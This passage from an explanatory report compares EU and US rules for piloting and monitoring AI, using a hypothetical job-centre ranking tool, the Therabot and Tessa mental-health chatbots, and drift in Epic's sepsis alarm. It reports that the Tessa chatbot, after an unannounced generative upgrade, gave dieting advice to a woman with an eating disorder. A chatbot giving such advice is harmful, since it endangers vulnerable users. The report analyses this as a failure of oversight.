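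Article 26 sets out the deployer's own duties. The job centre would have to monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions, pass relevant information to the provider, and suspend the tool if it appeared to present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. After a serious incident, it would have to inform the provider first and then the authority. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, which explains the draft guidance, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties if it cannot reach the provider, for example because the provider has not answered within 24 hours.

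This arrangement relies heavily on the provider's instructions, and the provider may know little about how job centres work. If the instructions mention only the tool's accuracy, the job centre could follow them fully without asking whether claimants had stopped coming in.

### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready, but made smaller changes to the articles on pilots and monitoring.

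| Article | Change in 2026 | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 26: deployer's monitoring | No change to the text, but a later start | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 60: real-world tests | Now also covers AI in products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2026 |
| 61: consent | None | 2 August 2026 |
| 72: provider's monitoring | Guidance with a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, replaces a compulsory template for the monitoring plan | 2 August 2026 |
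| 73: incident reports | No change to the text, but a new provision elsewhere sends some reports to the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2026 |

The AI Office receives reports mainly about systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. It must promptly pass the information to the national authority.

A new Article 60a lets EU countries allow tests of AI in products such as cars, aircraft and machinery, which have their own safety laws. It keeps most of Article 60's conditions, including consent, but omits the one on reversing outputs. The omission is understandable, since nobody can reverse a braking decision after a crash, and the condition would have given pedestrians little protection. But a pedestrian can be hurt in such a test without having agreed to it.

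Four of the five articles already formally apply, but they may have little effect before December 2027 because the Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk AI, among others. A system released before the new date comes under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is a system meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design stays the same.

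Until the Act's dates for high-risk duties pass, an organisation may find it easier to skip the pilot. If the job centre put the tool into full use in early 2027, those duties might not apply to it until 2030, though data protection and equality law would. A formal test of the same tool would seem to need a plan, approval and everyone's consent.

### The American exemption for pilots

The American memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), applies most of its safeguards to "high-impact" AI. It defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, health, employment or access to government services. A system can still be high-impact when a human makes the final decision. But if staff treat its output as one minor factor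 among several, the agency could conclude that the output isn't a principal basis and that the safeguards don't apply.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

- test it before deployment
- assess its likely impact, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it
- monitor it for adverse impacts
- train the staff who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
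- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

Monitoring must be able to detect "unforeseen circumstances" and changes in the system, its data or its context of use, so it covers both unintended consequences and drift. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply.

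A pilot of a proposed use is exempt from all seven practices if it meets four conditions:

- It is of limited scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- "When possible", people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed decision.
- The agency applies the minimum practices "where practicable".

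Only the second condition is easy to check. The memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months, so even a six-year pilot like Medicare's, which patients did not choose, would not exceed a stated limit. The chief AI officer, who certifies pilots, must also promote the agency's use of AI and so has a reason to want them to go ahead.

Read literally, the third condition would give a choice to the job centre's staff but not to claimants, because staff would type in the data and read the rankings, while claimants might never interact with the tool. A sensible official would read the condition more generously, but the text does not require that.

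OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to include pilots in their annual inventories of AI uses, and agencies publish a version of each inventory. An agency that waives a minimum practice for a system outside the pilot exemption must publish a summary of its reasons, but the memorandum has no matching requirement for exempt pilots.

### The job centre under both sets of rules

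States and local bodies run most American job centres, so the memorandum does not cover them. For the comparison, suppose a federal agency runs the American pilot as part of an employment programme for veterans.

| | European Union (Article 60 test) | United States (exempt pilot) |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | A national regulator, possibly by silence | The agency's own chief AI officer |
| Longest duration | Six months, plus six | No fixed limit |
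| Consent of claimants | Compulsory | When possible, if they count as interacting with the AI |
| Monitoring | Part of the test plan | Where practicable |
| Challenging a ranking | Staff must be able to reverse or disregard it | Human review and appeal, where practicable |
| Claims for damage | Under existing liability law | The memorandum creates no rights for the public |

The European test gives claimants better protection in nearly every row. Its weakness is that the regulator does not have to respond, whereas an American official must at least sign something. In the United States, a claimant who loses an interview would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

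### Where consent falls short

The argument for relying on consent is that adults can weigh a risk to themselves. If the job centre explains the tool honestly and a claimant wants to try it, forbidding the test would be disrespectful and wasteful. This is a good reason to ask people, but a weaker reason to regard the test as acceptable once they agree, partly because a pilot is meant to discover risks that nobody can yet describe to them.

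Claimants also depend on the people who ask for their consent, because the adviser who hands over the form may report on whether they are looking for work hard enough to keep their benefits. The form can promise that refusing has no consequences, but that only helps if the claimant believes it. Benefit recipients tend to distrust AI in welfare decisions, so if 98 of the 100 claimants signed, pressure would be a more likely explanation than enthusiasm. The centre could reduce the pressure by having an outside organisation ask for consent and by not telling advisers which claimants refused.

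The test may still affect claimants who refuse to take part, because interview places are limited. Suppose there are 20 places, and 60 claimants agree while 40 refuse. A proportional split would give 12 places to those who agreed and eight to those who refused. If the centre instead fills 16 places from the tool's ranking, only four are left for those who refused, and their average chance of an interview drops from 20% to 10%. That looks like the kind of detriment Article 61 rules out. The centre can avoid this by reserving eight places for those who refused and filling them in the old way.

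No such arrangement protects people who are not asked for their consent. If the tool works well, employers may hire more people from this job centre and fewer from the one across town. Claimants at the other centre are third parties with no right to refuse, because the Act gives that right to "subjects". The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* limits subjects to people who participate in the test, so it also excludes a claimant's children.

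Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, the passage that explains the EU Act's rules on testing, presents consent as one of several guarantees. Of the others, the requirement that outputs can be reversed probably helps claimants most, because it protects even those who felt unable to refuse.

### Whether lighter rules help people learn

The argument for lighter rules is that a full set of safeguards costs too much for an idea that may fail within a month. If every small trial needed the paperwork of a national rollout, agencies would run fewer trials. They might then introduce systems everywhere at once, when a fault could harm thousands of people instead of dozens. This worry is realistic because, under the European dates, a formal test may for now carry more duties than full use.

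The American exemption covers monitoring as well as paperwork. An agency that finds monitoring impracticable can run the pilot without it and learn very little. The job centre would know how many claimants got interviews, as it did before the pilot, but not whether the tool had passed over people whom employers would have hired. Amsterdam's welfare department measured wrong flags for each group during its pilot, which is how it learned that its model was flawed.

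Under the exemption, appeals also depend on what is practicable, which matters most to people who can't go elsewhere, such as a claimant with only one job centre. Appeals also alert the agency to errors that its own data may not show. The same exemption applies to public feedback, which is one of the few ways third parties can report harm to the agency.

A better exemption would distinguish between the practices by what each contributes. For a three-month trial, an agency could reasonably postpone the cost analysis and shorten the impact assessment. It would still have to monitor outcomes, hear appeals and take reports from anyone affected, including people who never used the tool. With 100 claimants a month, one staff member could probably do most of this by hand.

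## Mental health chatbots: a supervised trial and a product changed after its trial

A small team can monitor a hundred people by hand. Researchers at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire did this in a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that offers psychotherapy, by reading its replies and contacting users when something went wrong. Tessa, an older chatbot for preventing eating disorders, had also done well in a trial, but its vendor changed it afterwards. In 2023, a woman with a history of eating disorders used Tessa on the website of a charity that was closing its helpline, and it gave her dieting advice.

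### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a generative chatbot, so it composes each reply instead of picking one from a script. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) tested it on 210 adult volunteers with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use the app and 104 to a waiting list, which served as the comparison group. For four weeks the app sent its users daily prompts to chat. For the next four weeks they could still use it but got no prompts. According to its registration on Veeva, the trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis.

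Both groups improved, but Therabot's users improved more. The table shows the average fall in symptom scores after eight weeks. The figures come from a Medscape article that appears in Awesome Capital's *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025).

| Symptoms | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 7.93 points | 4.22 points | 3.71 points |
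| Anxiety | 3.18 points | 1.11 points | 2.07 points |
| Concerns about weight | 10.23 points | 3.70 points | 6.53 points |

Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), reports that users' depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% from their own starting point. If their 7.93-point drop was 51%, they started at about 15.5. If the waiting list started at the same level, its scores fell by about 27% without a chatbot, so roughly half of the users' improvement might have happened anyway.

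Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who had no part in the research, told Medscape that the benefit might come partly from the chatbot's novelty, and that people who join a chatbot study may already like the idea of using one. He also wondered whether being put on a waiting list had made the comparison group feel worse, which would make Therabot seem more effective than it is.

### How staff watched the conversations

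Hepburn reports in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that clinicians and researchers reviewed Therabot's replies, and a separate model screened the conversations for signs of a crisis. If the model detected any, the user saw a flashing button to connect to emergency services or a crisis line, and a member of the care team called or texted them. Therabot continued the conversation in the meantime. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, thought that ending the conversation could be dangerous for people who refused all other help. When Therabot gave an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice, the team contacted the user to correct it.

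Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct a reply. That is 14 and 12 interventions per 100 users, or about one for every four users overall, though one person may account for several.

Therabot may not have caused the 15 safety concerns. People with depression may have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and people on the waiting list had no chatbot conversations for staff to read, so the trial can't show whether Therabot made such thoughts more or less common. The 13 corrections, however, were for the chatbot's own errors. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,000 in all, so if Therabot replied once to each message, staff corrected about one reply in 2,100.

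### The same supervision for a million users

At the trial's rates, a million users would need about 142,000 safety interventions and 123,000 corrections over eight weeks, or about 4,700 a day in total. Staff would also have to read 260 million replies. At ten seconds each, that would take 720,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 2,000 people over the eight weeks.

The real workload could be higher, because the public includes people whom the trial excluded for being at greater risk. It could also be lower, because most people don't use such apps for long. Hepburn cites research in which only 4% of those who downloaded a mental health app were still using it after 15 days.

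The reading comes to about 43 minutes per user. Palmer (2025) studied a programme that combined AI with human support and did no worse than face-to-face therapy. Clinicians in that programme spent an average of 1.6 hours in sessions with each participant. A health service that pays for treatment might therefore be able to afford full supervision, but a free app probably could not.

Having people read every reply may also work badly. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that even motivated people struggle to stay alert for rare events for more than half an hour. A reviewer who read one reply every ten seconds would come across an error like Therabot's about once every six hours.

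The usual alternative is for software to choose which conversations people read. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a pilot of another chatbot in which 8% of participants triggered at least one safety alert. A clinician reviewed every alert, and none required a phone call. At the pilot's alert rate, a million users would include 80,000 with alerts, which is far more manageable, but the pilot excluded people with suicidal thoughts.

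This approach relies on the software missing very little, and researchers don't always measure what it misses. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, two researchers read transcripts twice a week but did not calculate rates of false alarms or missed cases. A trial in which staff read everything is the best opportunity to calculate these rates. The team can run the software alongside the readers, as in a shadow test, and count the problems that only the readers found.

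### Tessa's script and its trial

Jacobson had earlier worked on Tessa, a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders, with researchers from several universities and a company called X2AI, which later became Cass. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. Tessa led at-risk women aged 18 to 30 through eight scripted conversations on subjects such as body image, exercise and bingeing. The researchers excluded anyone who already had an eating disorder.

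The script did not prevent every bad reply. When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user answered, "Don't eat," and Tessa told her to pat herself on the back. Software also sorted some comments into positive and negative so that Tessa could vary its replies, which is why *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that it was ever truly rule-based. Still, staff could read every line of the script and rewrite any bad ones, whereas nobody can read every answer a generative chatbot might give.

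Seven reviewers checked the transcripts every month for six months. They reviewed more than 150,000 lines in at most 60 hours, and by the end were finding only minor errors. They advised continuing these reviews even after a chatbot was "finalized", because any later change could introduce new problems.

In the main trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022), researchers randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waiting list and followed them for six months. Concerns about weight and shape fell slightly more among Tessa's users than among women on the waiting list, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Tessa's users also had about twice the odds of staying free of an eating disorder. Tessa had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety or the belief that thin is ideal.

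The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity that had funded the work, put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who led the trial, told The Hospitalist (2022) that this was the fastest move from research to practice she had seen.

### The upgrade and the dieting advice

Later in 2022, Cass gave Tessa a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company made the same upgrade to all its products.

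NEDA was meanwhile struggling to run its helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used in the preceding year. Staff could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some people waited up to 11 days, according to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?*. On 31 March 2023, four days after the staff's vote to unionise was certified, the charity told them it would close the helpline. NEDA's board chair described "a transition to Tessa", expected around 1 June. Vice reported that the charity had asked helpline volunteers to become "testers" of the chatbot instead.

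Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in San Diego who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, heard about the closure and tried Tessa in late May. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon suggested losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500–1,000 calories. This advice can worsen an eating disorder, though a doctor might give it to some patients. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after receiving her screenshots, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

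The charity and the vendor disagree about much of what led to this.

| Question | NEDA | Cass |
|---|---|---|
| Had the charity agreed to generated answers? | No, and nobody had told it about them | Yes, they were part of the contract |
| Did a generated answer cause trouble earlier in 2023? | It does not know of the incident | Yes, NEDA reported one and Cass dealt with it |
| What went wrong in May? | At first, an attack on the chatbot; later, Cass's upgrade | "Bad actors" tried to trick Tessa, though some testers were genuinely concerned |
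| Was Tessa going to replace the helpline? | No, these were separate decisions | No public position |

Both accounts could be right if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody at NEDA realised that these might include generated answers. NEDA told Cheddar News that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". But its claim that the helpline and Tessa were separate matters is hard to reconcile with what its board chair told staff.

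The attack doesn't explain Maxwell's conversation well, because she had asked an ordinary question. Cass reported a 600% surge in traffic, but a news story about the helpline had just come out, and many people probably wanted to see what would replace it.

Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said nothing similar had come up among Tessa's 5,289 users, according to VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023). Yet in October 2022 the charity had passed on screenshots of Tessa telling the head of another eating disorder organisation to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Cass said this reply came from the script, and Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. The reply was milder than the advice to Maxwell, but it was a warning that Tessa was giving replies its designers had never approved.

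### Twenty-five messages

Thompson said that 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25, were "off messaging". Therabot's staff made 13 corrections in about 27,000 replies. The counts are not strictly comparable, because one correction might cover several messages and NEDA didn't explain how the 25 were found. But the rates are close enough to suggest that supervision accounts for much of Therabot's better safety record. Therabot's team contacted users who had received a bad reply. HuffPost's *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023) reports that the public learned of Tessa's bad replies because Maxwell and another user, Alexis Conason, recognised the advice as harmful and posted about it. Someone in the middle of an illness might have followed the advice instead.

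At the pace of Tessa's original reviewers, one person could have read 25,000 messages in about ten hours. Reading a random tenth of them would have taken about an hour and had a 93% chance of turning up at least one of the 25 (1 − 0.9²⁵), assuming those 25 were scattered evenly. They were probably clustered in a few conversations, which would lower the chance somewhat. The published accounts don't mention anyone continuing the monthly reviews after Tessa's launch.

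### Three changes at once

| | When researchers studied Tessa | By late May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Replies from a script | The script plus generated answers |
| Users | Women at high risk who had no eating disorder | Visitors to the charity's website, including people with an eating disorder |
| Human support | Monthly transcript reviews, with the helpline open | The helpline closing |

The dieting advice most likely came from the change to the system. The change in users, which was deliberate, made the advice more dangerous. Before the launch, Fitzsimmons-Craft said that NEDA would offer Tessa to people who screened positive for an eating disorder as well as to those at risk. During Tessa's development, the researchers had excluded people who screened positive and told them how to reach NEDA's helpline and other services.

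The loss of the helpline can't have caused the advice, but it may have done more harm overall because it affected people who never used Tessa. A teenager who turns to the helpline and finds nobody there leaves no transcript, so even a perfect review of Tessa's conversations would not reveal this harm.

### What a trial result covers

A trial tests one version of a system, with certain users and a certain amount of human support. If any of those three things changes, some of the evidence may still apply. In 2023, Tessa's trial was still reasonable evidence for the scripted conversations, but it had not tested generated answers.

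Therabot could go through all three changes as it becomes a product. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), by July 2026 it was in beta testing, several trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to start, and Jacobson and Heinz had founded a company to release it. The version in the 2025 trial used Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, two language models from 2023, so a commercial version will probably run on something newer. The trial can't show whether that version is better, though it may well be.

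Dartmouth's 2025 announcement describes some of the trial's users as diagnosed with an eating disorder, but *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that they were only at high risk of one. A clinic that relied on the announcement might offer Therabot to patients unlike anyone in the trial, much as NEDA did with Tessa.

Removing the supervision would affect the evidence on safety most. Staff stepped in only 28 times, so they probably contributed little to the average improvement in symptoms. But nobody knows what would have happened to the users they contacted if staff had not stepped in. When the results came out, Heinz said that no generative chatbot was ready to work in mental health without supervision.

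Developers can reasonably object that they can't run a new trial for every update. Grow Therapy, a US company whose staff wrote *Scalable Oversight* with Stanford researchers, uses a less demanding method for its AI coach, which clients use between therapy sessions. Before release, a language model grades each new version on simulated conversations, and staff compare samples of its grades with human ratings. Versions that pass go to some clients while other clients keep the old version. Clinicians then read some of the real conversations, mostly ones with safety alerts, low grades or unusual length, plus a random sample of the rest.

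The clinicians found that the safety system was interrupting people with panic-like symptoms and needlessly sending them to crisis services. The company adjusted it and reports that it still detects real emergencies. This is the company's own assessment, but the method is sensible, especially the random sample. Simulated conversations test only for problems that their designers thought of. Dieting advice is an obvious problem to test for in an eating disorder chatbot, so simulated conversations alone would probably have stopped Tessa's upgrade. They suit small updates, but moving from a script to generated answers is a large enough change to need a new trial.

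### Newer trials and what regulators expect

Some of the newer research claims more than it can support. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 305 users followed without a comparison group. Even if none of them had come to harm, the true rate could be as high as 1% by the rule of three. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger design, which randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. This can separate the benefit of a specialised chatbot from that of talking to any chatbot, but groups of about 60 are too small to find rare harms.

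Monitoring is the weakest part of this research. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that only two, including Therabot's, formally monitored adverse events. None of the 21 defined an adverse event. So when a study reports no adverse events, its researchers may not have looked for them.

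An advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration has called for AI-specific definitions of adverse events, safety monitoring after release and a way to pass users in crisis to a human. In their guidance, the World Health Organization and the UK government also expect chatbots to detect a crisis and avoid encouraging dependence. Illinois, Nevada and Utah have passed laws that restrict or ban AI chatbots in mental health care.

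Monitoring after release would have helped most with Tessa, but it requires the operator to know when the system has changed. By its own account, NEDA went at least five months without knowing that Tessa had changed. Chan and colleagues had recommended keeping track of every change to a chatbot and the reason for it. A charity that uses a vendor's software can do this only if its contract requires the vendor to announce changes in advance.

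## A hospital sepsis alarm: why the same model performs differently elsewhere

Tessa gave dangerous advice after its vendor changed the software, but an AI system's performance can also change while its software stays the same. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm used by hundreds of US hospitals, has performed very differently from one hospital to the next. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the illness becomes obvious.

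Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use to keep patients' records, released the alarm in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a risk score for each patient from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and a lower score catches more cases but causes more false alarms. Epic built the first version using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

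### The 2021 evaluation at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in 2018 and 2019. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (about 7%). At a threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), even though it flagged 6,971 stays (18% of all stays). Only 843 of the flagged stays (about 12%) involved sepsis.

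In most of those 843 cases, doctors had given antibiotics promptly anyway. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received them promptly, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

The researchers also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76–0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

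Part of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Andrew Wong, one of the Michigan researchers, told MedCity News (2021) that Epic had used hospital billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted, which may be accurate but don't help the patient.

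According to TechTarget, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, had not tuned the model to the hospital, and had shown that it could find 183 patients whom staff might have missed. The last point is fair, but the complaint about the threshold is weaker, because with a higher threshold the model would have missed even more than 67% of cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

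A second Michigan study raised a more basic doubt, about whether the alarm could detect sepsis before doctors suspected it. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes tests on 77,000 adult patients. The AUC was 0.87 when researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. It was about 0.53 when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, according to HealthITAnalytics. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that some of the data in the record reflected clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. A hospital that calculated only the first figure could have missed that the alarm largely repeated what its doctors already thought.

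### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version that combines many decision trees and that hospitals can train on data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. For each health system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

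| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Threshold that caught 60% | Patients without sepsis wrongly flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

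The new version did better than the original at every site. On the same patients, the original had an AUC of 0.65–0.84, and only 7–14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83–0.86, also proved much more accurate than its earlier ones. But a hospital still can't copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35 instead of its own 14, it would have caught well under 60% of its sepsis cases.

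Other recent evaluations had similar results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 in a shadow test at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area health system. It also cites a 2025 study in one hospital's emergency department, where the new version reached an AUC of 0.90 and the original 0.77.

A meta-analysis described in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* gives the sepsis model an average of only 0.65, but Epic points out that most of the underlying studies tested its first-generation models. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the current version, but it remains relevant because more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025, four years after the first Michigan results.

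These AUCs also overstate the alarm's performance, because most of them evaluate it only once per patient. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version, without local training, at three hospitals around Boston. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86. When they evaluated the score every hour, by whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

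The hourly measure is closer to what a nurse experiences. Wong and colleagues measured higher AUCs (0.75–0.86) when they judged each score separately, perhaps because their four systems had trained the model locally. Even so, staff would have handled 21–35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

### How many alerts are correct

The share of alerts that are correct depends on the model's sensitivity and specificity and on the base rate, which is the share of patients who have the condition:

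correct share = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The share of alerts that are correct is the number of true alerts divided by the total number of true and false alerts. The original model's results at Michigan correspond to a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. At a base rate of 7%, 70 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 23 of them. It also flags 158 of the 930 patients without sepsis, so 23 of its 181 alerts are correct, or about 13%.

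Suppose a hospital with a base rate of 2% installs the same model, and the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The model flags about 7 of the 20 patients with sepsis and 167 of the other 980, so under 4% of its alerts are correct. The total number of alerts falls only from 181 to 173. A hospital that monitored only how often the alarm went off would not notice that its alerts were less than a third as likely to be correct.

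In practice, sensitivity and specificity often change along with the base rate. At Tuttle and colleagues' hospitals, sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 (7.0%) as in those under 34 (0.7%). Only 14% of alerts for the older group were correct, compared with 23% for the younger group, although the difference in base rates alone would have made the older group's alerts far more reliable. The model wrongly flagged 32% of older patients without sepsis and under 1% of younger ones, probably because older patients have more abnormal readings for other reasons. The formula shows what a change in base rate would do by itself, but a hospital still has to measure sensitivity and specificity on its own patients.

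### Four changes that can look alike

If the share of correct alerts falls and Epic hasn't altered the model, the hospital needs to know which of four things has changed.

| What changed | Hospital example | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The laboratory returns blood counts later, so the model has to work without them | Missing values and the usual range of each input, week by week |
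| Base rate | A new short-stay unit brings in many healthier patients | Share of patients with sepsis, under one fixed definition |
| Relation between signs and illness | During a pandemic, fever and fast breathing more often come from a new virus | Sensitivity and specificity at the same threshold, for similar patients |
| Workflow | Staff begin to mute repeat alerts for eight hours | Alerts that staff actually saw, and the time from alert to treatment |

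Changes in inputs can matter a great deal, and they are the quickest to detect because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. For example, the new version's scores are unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients whose sepsis began in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Faster blood tests might help them, but adjusting the threshold would not.

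The base rate of sepsis can appear to change when only the definition has changed. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and found base rates of 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2%. At the thresholds they judged best balanced, 11% of alerts were correct under the first definition and 6–7% under the other two. A hospital that switched definitions during monitoring could mistake the resulting change for drift.

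Triggers for a new evaluation need equally careful wording. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan that calls for a new evaluation if the base rate shifts by more than 10% or the AUC falls below 0.72. If "10%" meant percentage points, a sepsis rate of 7% could drop to zero without setting off the first trigger. The original model's AUC at Michigan would have set off the second.

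If only the base rate has changed, sensitivity and specificity should stay about the same. If they change too, the same signs may mean something different. In cancer patients, for example, chemotherapy can disturb blood counts without infection. A study of nine hospitals found that the original model performed worse where cancer, multiple conditions and sepsis itself were more common (Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the COVID-19 pandemic changed many things at once, and that models built before it performed unpredictably.

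A different mix of patients can also lower the AUC. In Dutta and colleagues' shadow test, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department but 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill and patients are therefore harder to tell apart. If intensive care patients become a larger share of those monitored, the overall AUC could fall even though the model works as well as before in every unit. Hospitals should therefore compare each unit with its own past results.

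Workflow changes can make a model less useful even if its scores stay the same. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each alarm, the hourly AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early false alarm, which then muted the correct alert. Wong and colleagues nevertheless recommend muting strategies, because staff can't cope with so many alerts. A hospital can test a muting rule on its stored scores before using it on patients.

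### When a helpful alarm looks inaccurate

Once staff act on an alarm, the hospital's records no longer show what would have happened without it. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would get worse without treatment. Staff treat all 100, and the treatment works for half of the 60. The records then show that only 30 of the 100 got worse, so the alarm appears to be right 30% of the time rather than 60%, and the 30 patients it helped are counted as false alarms. If the treatment had worked for all 60, all 100 alarms would look false.

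Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* with a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the prediction looks wrong. Clinicians may then stop trusting a model that works. Retraining the model on the new records could be worse, because it would learn that patients with these signs usually recover and might stop flagging them.

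This seems unlikely to explain the poor results at Michigan in 2021, although *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility for results of that kind. Epic's reply described what would have happened "if the Epic model was used in real time", which implies that staff had not been acting on its alerts.

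The records can also make the alarm look more accurate than it is. Under the definition Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts a cautious doctor to do both for someone whose organs are failing for another reason, the false alarm is recorded as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the new version's accuracy. If so, it would also have biased the comparison with the original in the new version's favour, because staff could not see the original's scores during the study.

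The effect was probably not large. The share of patients recorded as having sepsis did not rise when the four systems switched versions. In the Mass General Brigham shadow test, where no clinician saw the scores, 20% of flagged patients had sepsis at the same 60% sensitivity, within the 13–26% that Wong and colleagues found.

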